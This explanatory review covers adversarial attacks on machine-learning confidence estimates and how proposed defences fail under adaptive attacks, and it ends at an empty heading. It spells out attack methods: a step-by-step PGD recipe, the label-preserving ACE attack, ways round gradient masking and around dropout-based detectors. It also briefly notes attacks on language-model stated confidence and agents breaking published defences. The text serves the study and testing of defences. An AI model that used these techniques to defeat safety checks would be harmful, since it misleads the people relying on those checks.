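# Defences against adversarial manipulation of confidence estimates, and how they fare under adaptive attacks

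## How confidence is estimated and how an attacker changes it

A confidence estimate is a number that accompanies a machine-learning model's output and should reflect how likely that output is to be correct. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph of a mole "benign" may give the label a confidence of 0.97 or 0.55, and a clinic can treat the two cases differently. Uncertainty is the reverse of confidence. People and software use these numbers to decide whether to trust an output, reject it or send it to a person for review.

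This gives attackers a reason to manipulate the confidence estimate. Deliberate changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network give a wrong answer. Similar changes can alter only the confidence and leave the answer the same. Researchers have proposed many defences, including Bayesian methods, ensembles of models, recalibration, training on attacked inputs, detectors of unfamiliar inputs and mathematical guarantees. How well a defence works depends greatly on what the attacker knows. A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence being tested, whereas an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to try to defeat it.

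### What the number is for

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe such a system as a classifier h paired with a function g that scores each input x. The system returns h(x) only if g(x) is at least the threshold τ. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give a typical case. A ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, is right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If it skips the 20% of images it is least confident about, its accuracy on the rest rises to about 99.5%.

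Rejected inputs usually go to a person or a backup system. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, imagine a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain ones to a human. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe a diagnostic network that passes the decision to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its vision network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear.

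Confidence is also used to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits will assign a digit to a photograph of a shoe, but it should do so with very low confidence. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made this one of their two tests of a good uncertainty estimate. In each of these uses, someone has to choose a confidence threshold, normally using data that nobody has attacked.

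### How the number is computed

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For three classes with logits (3, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the first class, and the softmax confidence is the largest probability, 0.84.

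Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes and is calculated as H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the logits above, H is 0.52 (in natural logarithms), and the maximum is 1.10.

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, but it comes from a single set of learned weights. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a network can assign a class probability 1 on an input far from its training data, because no data constrains the learned function there. A common remedy is to collect several predictions for the same input and measure how much they disagree, for instance by their variance.

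Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at test time and runs the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use five networks by default. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities, and disagreement among them counts as uncertainty.

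The ensemble takes more compute than the other method because each member needs its own training run, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate it the gold standard in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

Researchers commonly split uncertainty into two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness or ambiguity in the data. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "5" or an "S". Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when someone who has never studied mushrooms must judge by appearance whether one is poisonous. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

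Entropy is often used to measure aleatoric uncertainty and variance to measure epistemic uncertainty, but the correspondence is loose. If two networks both give an input the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and their variance is zero. If one instead gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the variance is as large as it can be. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is itself a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and its input features. An attacker therefore has several numbers to target, and a change that moves one may hardly affect another.

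### Calibration and ranking are different properties

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

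ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated and that ECE grew with network size. Galil and colleagues later compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and found that calibration worsened with size in some families of architecture and improved in others.

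A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for selective prediction. Galil and colleagues show this with two imaginary models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and reports 0.95 for every prediction. Its ECE is 0, but no confidence threshold can separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. Model B is right 40% of the time and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4, but an investor who ignores every prediction below 0.5 avoids all the wrong ones and keeps all the right ones.

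Model B has good ranking. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model B scores 1, and Model A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

Recalibration may therefore do little for selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot prove that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which inputs are accepted at a given coverage. In their tests on three networks, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, consistently improved ECE but left selective performance largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues had reported that temperature scaling usually improves ranking as well. The two results are compatible because dividing the logits can reorder the top probabilities of different inputs, though Rabanser and Papernot argue that this effect is inherently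 limited.

An attacker can damage either property. If every confidence falls by half, the ranking stays the same, but the system may reject everything because the operator's threshold has not changed.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

The earlier logits (3, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.84, so a system that rejects anything below 0.7 accepts the answer. An attacker then alters the input slightly, and the logits become (1.5, 1.3, 0). Their exponentials are 4.48, 3.67 and 1, which sum to 9.15, so the largest probability is 4.48/9.15, or 0.49. The first class still has the highest probability, so the label does not change, but the system now rejects the answer.

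The example also works in reverse. Suppose an unaltered input has logits (1.5, 1.3, 0) and the predicted label is wrong. The threshold correctly rejects the prediction. If the attacker can change the logits to (3, 1, 0), the same wrong label passes the threshold with a confidence of 0.84.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) expresses both cases as one optimisation problem. Let U(x) be the measured uncertainty for input x, δ the change the attacker adds, and ε the largest change allowed (the perturbation budget).

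- Overconfidence attack: minimise U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Underconfidence attack: maximise U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. For images this is usually the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.01. An attacker who also wants to keep the label adds the condition that the predicted class must still have the highest probability.

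An overconfidence attack undermines integrity, because the system accepts what it should have stopped. Ledda and colleagues describe software that counts people in a crowd for the police. In bad light it undercounts, and the attack removes the wide error margin that would normally warn the officers. An underconfidence attack undermines availability, for instance by flooding a doctor with cases that are marked as doubtful but need no extra attention.

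Attacks on uncertainty are harder to evaluate than ordinary attacks on the predicted label, because nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a single photograph. Ledda and colleagues therefore define an attack's success statistically, by how far it breaks the link between high uncertainty and actual error. In their 2024 paper, they argue that the more elaborate goals in the literature, including those of four attacks on calibration from other researchers, all combine raising uncertainty on some inputs with lowering it on others.

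### How an attacker finds the change

A typical photograph given to a classifier contains about 150,000 numbers, and random changes to them mostly cancel out. The attacker needs the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise a chosen quantity, and how fast that quantity would rise. The standard way to use the gradient is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still calls it the standard first-order attack, meaning the standard attack that uses only gradients. An attacker can use PGD to change a model's uncertainty as follows.

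1. Pick a random starting point within the budget ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the uncertainty U with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel by a small fixed step α: upwards along the gradient for an underconfidence attack, downwards for an overconfidence attack.
4. Project the result back into the budget, so that any pixel now more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of the permitted range.
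5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until U stops improving, then try other random starting points and keep the best result.

One round of an underconfidence attack is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇U(x))), where Π is the projection in step 4. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size α of 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

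Mądry and colleagues used the classification loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, in place of the list's U. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five example images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This evidence is about classification loss and doesn't establish whether PGD finds the worst case for a variance over thirty dropout passes, so an attacker may have to try several objectives.

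Step 2 requires access to the model's internals, which a white-box attacker has and can use to compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, sometimes just the label. Black-box attackers usually build or download a substitute model, compute gradients on that, and rely on perturbations often transferring from one network to another. Transfer is imperfect. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones.

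### An attack that keeps every label

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presented the first algorithm that attacks only the uncertainty estimate. The algorithm, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), lowers the model's confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label.

The motivating example for ACE is a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. An attacker wants the lender to choose applicants who will default. An ordinary attack would lower the model's accuracy, which a lender who monitors accuracy would notice, but ACE leaves accuracy unchanged.

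The algorithm computes only one gradient per image, that of the confidence in the predicted label, and takes its sign. It then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence if the prediction is right, or raises it if the prediction is wrong. If this changes the label, the algorithm halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and it returns the original image if every attempt changes the label. The black-box version computes its gradients on a substitute, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks, and queries the target only for labels.

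Galil and El-Yaniv scored the damage on ImageNet by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, multiplied here by 1,000. Lower is better. The white-box results, with pixel values between 0 and 1, were these:

| Target | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | 69.1 | 81.0 | 291.5 | 553.3 |
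| EfficientNetB0 with adversarial training, softmax | 73.4 | 78.5 | 144.7 | 569.9 |
| ResNet50, softmax | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50s | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50s | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 89.7 | 112.0 | 377.3 | 624.8 |
| MobileNetV2, Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 94.7 | 109.4 | 343.2 | 622.9 |

EfficientNetB0 classifies 77.67% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. At that accuracy, random confidence scores would give an AURC of about 223, and the worst possible ordering, with every wrong answer ranked above every right one, would give about 558. The attack raised the AURC to 553 (last column). If a user had accepted only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, nearly all of them would have been wrong.

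The defences in the table helped somewhat at the middle budget and hardly at all at the largest. At ε = 0.0005, an ensemble of ten networks had half the AURC of a single ResNet50, and adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data, did about as well for EfficientNetB0. At ε = 0.005, the ensemble had lost most of its advantage, and the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training prepares a network for the larger changes that flip a label, and that training on ACE itself might help more.

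The attack was weaker without access to the target, but still strong. EfficientNetB0 went from 69.1 to 185.1 at ε = 0.005 and to 300.9 at ε = 0.05. ResNet50 fared worse, reaching 456.6 at the larger budget, presumably because the substitute also consisted of ResNet50s. The ensemble of five showed the same pattern, with 290.8 when the attacker's substitute used other architectures and 381 when it used the same one.

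A defence can look more robust than it is if testers attack only the confidence score it reports, because attacking a different score often did more harm. Against Monte Carlo dropout, a perturbation aimed at the plain softmax score of a single pass did more harm than one aimed at the entropy over all the passes, except at the smallest budgets. SelectiveNet, a network with a separate built-in component that decides what to reject, behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10, one version had an error rate of 0.67% among the answers it accepted. Attacking the rejection component raised this to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax score raised it to 8.29%.

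Two things limit the threat. First, the attacker has to know which answers are right, or have another model that guesses well, although the lender's enemy could skip this and raise confidence in every "approve". Second, an ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding would erase the two smallest white-box perturbations. Those two work only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the model. The black-box budget of 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness steps, which is large enough to survive rounding.

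ACE (2021) targets image classifiers, but newer kinds of model have the same weakness. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the confidence language models state in words can shift without any change in the answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an attack on models that give free-text answers about images. The attack changes the confidence while keeping the answer identical byte for byte. The attacked measures included the likelihood of the output, the model's evaluation of its own answer, and probes that read confidence from the network's internal state. None of the attacked measures stayed both informative and robust. The study did not attack methods that sample several answers and compare their meanings.

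## What a test of a defence can establish

An ensemble of ten networks helped against the ACE attack at one budget but hardly at all at a larger one, so whether it works as a defence depends on the attacker's budget. It also depends on what the attacker knows and which score they target, and on how the testers measure the damage and which attacks they run.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the defence's claims wrong. They ask testers to assume, as cryptographers have long done, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.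 The random choices in Monte Carlo dropout qualify because the network draws new ones for every pass, but a fixed secret number added to every confidence score does not, since an attacker can compare the scores with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

Attackers must also keep to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, an attack that needs changes of 0.03 may show that the claim is of little use, but doesn't disprove it.

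### Ceilings and floors

If a model's confidence barely changes over 1,000 steps of PGD, either no harmful change to the input exists within the budget or PGD failed to find one. The result alone is not enough to tell which. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, because the tester has the altered input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

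Attacks can only establish an upper bound on a defence's robustness. Establishing a lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change within a stated limit.

In an invented example, a selective classifier handles 1,000 inputs properly, accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Three attacks reverse 100, 250 and 400 of these decisions. Some of the reversals overlap, and together the attacks reverse 480 different decisions. An attacker can try all three on each input and keep whichever works, so the defence holds on at most 52% of inputs. Using the attacks' average success rate would give 75%, and using only the strongest attack would give 60%, both of which are too high. A fourth attack that reversed 30 more decisions would lower the ceiling to 49%, and failed attacks could not raise it. If a certificate covered 200 of the inputs,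 the true figure would then lie between 20% and 49%.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines two self-tuning versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a search for the smallest change that changes the predicted label, and a black-box search. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

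An improvement in average robustness doesn't rule out severe failures under some attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths. In the worst case over attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Carlini and colleagues say that a defence must survive fixed attacks, but that surviving them is very weak evidence of robustness. A strong published attack run with its default settings isn't adaptive, because its designers tuned it on older defences. Ledda and colleagues describe an early detector based on Monte Carlo dropout that caught nearly all fixed attacks but almost no adaptive ones.

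In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences with adaptive tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests of their own, and defeated every one using existing techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

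Five of the thirteen cases, all on CIFAR-10, show the range of mistakes:

| Defence | Original result | After the re-test | What the re-testers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% | Removed a numerically unstable calculation, then tried each wrong class as a target |
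| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% accuracy | 0% | Took larger and more numerous steps, repeated the attack, added a different one |
| Mixup inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% (42.5% without the defence) | Averaged gradients over the defence's random choices |
| The Odds Are Odd, a detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | Imitated the logits of an ordinary image |

Breaking the diversity ensemble took hardly any ingenuity. Its designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, and repeating it a few times, reduced accuracy to zero.

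The detector is more relevant to confidence because it works on logits. It adds random noise to an input and checks how much the gap between the predicted class's logit and the others changes. It catches the abnormally confident images that PGD tends to produce. It also catches images from attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because these lie right beside the boundary between two classes, where noise easily flips the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and altered their input until its logits matched that image's. The confidence then looked normal, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, though it still flagged some clean images.

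Later papers found similar failures. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that failed under later analysis. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved and many evaluations as lacking rigour. Adversarial training has withstood later attacks, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, transfers poorly between threat models, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found most of 12 recent language-model defences far weaker under adaptive attack than first reported.

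Most of this history concerns attacks on the predicted label. Defences of confidence probably don't do much better, since attackers use the same gradients to manipulate both labels and confidence, but the re-tests of label defences don't prove this. Re-testing may also be getting easier. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. By early 2025, the AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* were breaking some published defences unaided, and agents have improved greatly since.

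### Gradient masking

Many of the broken defences relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the harmful inputs in place. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, presented at a 2018 conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking, and their attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

They describe three causes. A defence may include a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. It may make random choices, which make the gradient from a single pass unreliable. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back to the pixels.

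Masking can also happen by accident, and extreme confidence is a common cause. If the logits are (200, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, the other two classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷. These are too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly (1, 0, 0). The usual classification loss then has a gradient of exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 gives (2, 0, 0) and probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, which restores the gradient without changing the label.

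Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and that dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They proposed a loss made of ratios between logit differences, which rescaling doesn't affect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same unintended effect in classifiers for voting data, where fully saturated confidence produced zero gradients and a modified version of that loss overcame the problem. Temperature scaling also divides the logits, so recalibrating a model can change how robust it appears under PGD without changing any of its predicted labels.

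Testers have several standard answers to masking. If the defence is random, they average the gradient over many random draws at every step. For a model f and a random transformation t of the input, this uses the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where E is the average over the draws. The averaging has to happen inside the attack. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, had survived a test that ran separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. Averaging the gradients removed nearly all of the defence's benefit.

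If a step in a defence has no usable gradient, testers run the real step on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth function on the backward pass. Many defences clean an image and return a very similar one, so the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One defence, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used smooth replacements. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their results.

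Testers can also search without gradients, either by estimating slopes from small changes in the model's scores or by using only its labels. This is slow, sometimes taking more than 100,000 queries, and in 2019 it worked poorly against randomised models. Testers can also compute the perturbation on a similar undefended model and apply it to the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues caution that even the best of these transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely refute a claim of 50% robustness or less.

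Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the damage.
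- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.

An attacker with no limit on changes to an image can replace it altogether, so an attack can succeed on every image. A budget of 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then beat guessing, and no confidence score can rank right answers above wrong ones, because every input gets the same score. Yet the error-correcting ensemble reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget on a ten-class task, where guessing gives about 10%. Its designers took the fall to 40% as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

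The same mistake recurs in tests of other kinds of defence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers who altered gradients to prevent the reconstruction of training data had tested their defences with fixed attacks. Attacks adapted in simple ways recovered substantially more private information.

### Attacks that fail for their own reasons

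An attack can also fail because of poor settings or a bug. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks. The same improved version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

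*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect weak attacks by planting a weakness in the defended network and checking whether the attack finds it. The researchers replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to distinguish slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the full budget, the largest change the attack may make. The modified network gives the full-budget copies a different label from the original, so adversarial inputs certainly exist within the budget. An attack that can't find any is too weak to support a claim about the real defence.

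Of thirteen published evaluations of defences, eleven failed this check. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They also test defences that reject suspicious inputs with an inverted check, in which the attack must find a change that the detector flags. This exposes attacks that ignore the detector but still pass the ordinary check.

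*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible without attacking it. Suppose a system withstands changes of size up to ε by either classifying an input correctly or rejecting it. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of size up to ε/2. Given an altered input, this classifier searches everything within ε/2 for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. The search succeeds if the detector accepts the clean original, which lies within that distance. Any point it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct. The search is far too slow for practical use, but a detector's claimed robustness still implies that such a classifier exists. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier was far more robust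 than any that had been built.

### What changes when the target is confidence

These methods come from work on attacks on labels, where success is easy to recognise. Testers have no true uncertainty to compare a confidence estimate with, so they can detect damage to confidence only across many inputs, and different measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers with confidence 0.9 and 30 wrong ones with confidence 0.5. Its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.22. An attacker then moves every confidence to 0.7. The AUROC falls to 0.5 because confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, but the ECE improves to 0 because exactly 70% of the answers are right. A tester who looked only at ECE would wrongly conclude that the attack had improved the model.

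The attack must also suit the score the system uses. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. If a system rejects inputs by their variance over dropout passes, the tester must judge success by that variance. But minimising it directly is not always the best way to lower it. In 2023 experiments, Ledda and colleagues got lower variance by pushing every pass towards the class the model already favoured. It therefore makes sense to keep the measure of success fixed and try several losses.

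A test's result also depends on which altered image the attack saves. When an attack pushes an input towards another class, uncertainty first rises as the input approaches the boundary, then falls as the new class takes over. Conventional attack code counts the first misclassified image as a success and saves it, even though its uncertainty may be near the peak. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty fell consistently when they always saved the least uncertain image instead.

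Those experiments covered only overconfidence attacks. A defence could pass them all by reporting low confidence for everything, and the system would then send every case to a person. Carlini and colleagues ask the designers of any defence that rejects inputs to show how much accuracy on clean inputs it loses at each threshold. An underconfidence attack can force further rejections, so testers need to count the correct answers that the system rejects both on clean inputs and under attack.

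## Bayesian uncertainty as a detector of attacks

In 2017 several groups hoped that disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout passes would expose attacks. An altered image should lie in a region where the network has seen no training data, so the passes should disagree about it, and a system could reject images that cause too much disagreement. Other researchers went further and argued that full Bayesian neural networks are inherently resistant to attacks. Both defences worked well against fixed attacks but badly against adaptive ones, although the dropout detector did make attacks harder.

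### The dropout detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A small malicious change doesn't alter what a picture shows, so it presumably pushes the image off that surface. Training data doesn't constrain the network there, so copies of the network with different units switched off can give different answers.

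To measure the disagreement, one runs T passes and collects the class probabilities p₁, …, p_T. The uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ p_t‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals the variance of each class's probability across the passes, added up over the classes. Suppose three passes on a two-class problem give (0.90, 0.10), (0.80, 0.20) and (0.85, 0.15). U is then about 0.003. If they give (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3), U is about 0.17. The detector flags an input when U exceeds a threshold τ, so with τ = 0.02 it would flag only the second.

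Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes and measured performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random unattacked one. They also combined U with a density estimate, which measures how close an image's internal representation lies to those of training images from the predicted class. The combined detector had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN (photographed house numbers). The unattacked images included copies with random noise, so the detector could not succeed merely by flagging every altered image.

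Their results already showed that U can be unreliable, even against an iterative attack that isn't adapted to the detector. One version of the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and it raised U above the original image's value for 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Another version continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point, and raised U for only 4.0%, because the image had by then moved beyond the peak of uncertainty at the class boundary. The combined detector still had an AUROC of 95.4% against the second version, because the density score fell for nearly all the images.

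### The re-test and the repaired attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout detector on its own. With 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02, the dropout detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean MNIST images.

 The results were as follows:

| Attack | Aimed at the detector? | Dataset | Result |
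|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple attacks (fast gradient sign, JSMA) | No | MNIST | 96% detected |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | No | MNIST | 75% detected |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | No | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected |
| First adaptive attack | Yes | Not stated | 60% detected |
| Repaired adaptive attack | Yes | Not stated | 98% of attacks succeed |

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

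‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where x′ is the altered image and the loss ℓ falls as the logit of the chosen class rises above the others. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack ignores the size of the change. The attack searches for a good value, but one exists only if the gradient of ℓ stays roughly the same size throughout.

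For their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner added an extra class meaning "attacked", with a logit equal to (1 + U − τ) times the largest ordinary logit. If the largest ordinary logit is 10, τ is 0.02 and U is 0.05, the extra class has the highest logit, 10 × 1.03 = 10.3, which corresponds to the detector raising an alarm. If U is 0.01 instead, its logit is only 9.9. An attack that gives the chosen wrong class the highest logit therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The same method had defeated other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the attacks.

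The cause was the scale of U. It depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude when logits vary by about one, so no single value of c worked and the search rarely made progress. If the testers had stopped there, they would have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust, when the attack had failed because its loss was badly scaled.

The repaired attack leaves U out. It draws several random dropout patterns and holds them fixed, which gives several ordinary networks, and then sums the usual logit-based loss ℓ over them. Once enough of these networks predict the same wrong label, a network with a new random pattern will almost certainly predict it too, so U falls. This is consistent with Ledda and colleagues' later finding that pushing every pass towards one class lowers variance more than minimising the variance directly.

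The detector forced attackers to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average size of the change, measured in the L2 (Euclidean) norm, rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change was still invisible. On MNIST 90% of black-box attacks computed on a similar network also succeeded against the defended network, or 98% with changes of average size 4.23. Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, because it made a white-box attack nearly as hard as a black-box one. Their attack didn't limit the size of the change, so the 98% success rate doesn't rule out robustness to much smaller changes.

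Later papers sometimes cite this result more favourably. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes detection by density and Bayesian uncertainty as the most robust of the ten defences against white-box attacks. That is fair for MNIST if the defences are ranked by how much the attacker has to change the image. But on CIFAR-10 the density detector failed even against the fixed attack, because it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals. The dropout detector ranked first there, but nearly every adaptive attack evaded it.

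### Mutual information and predictive entropy

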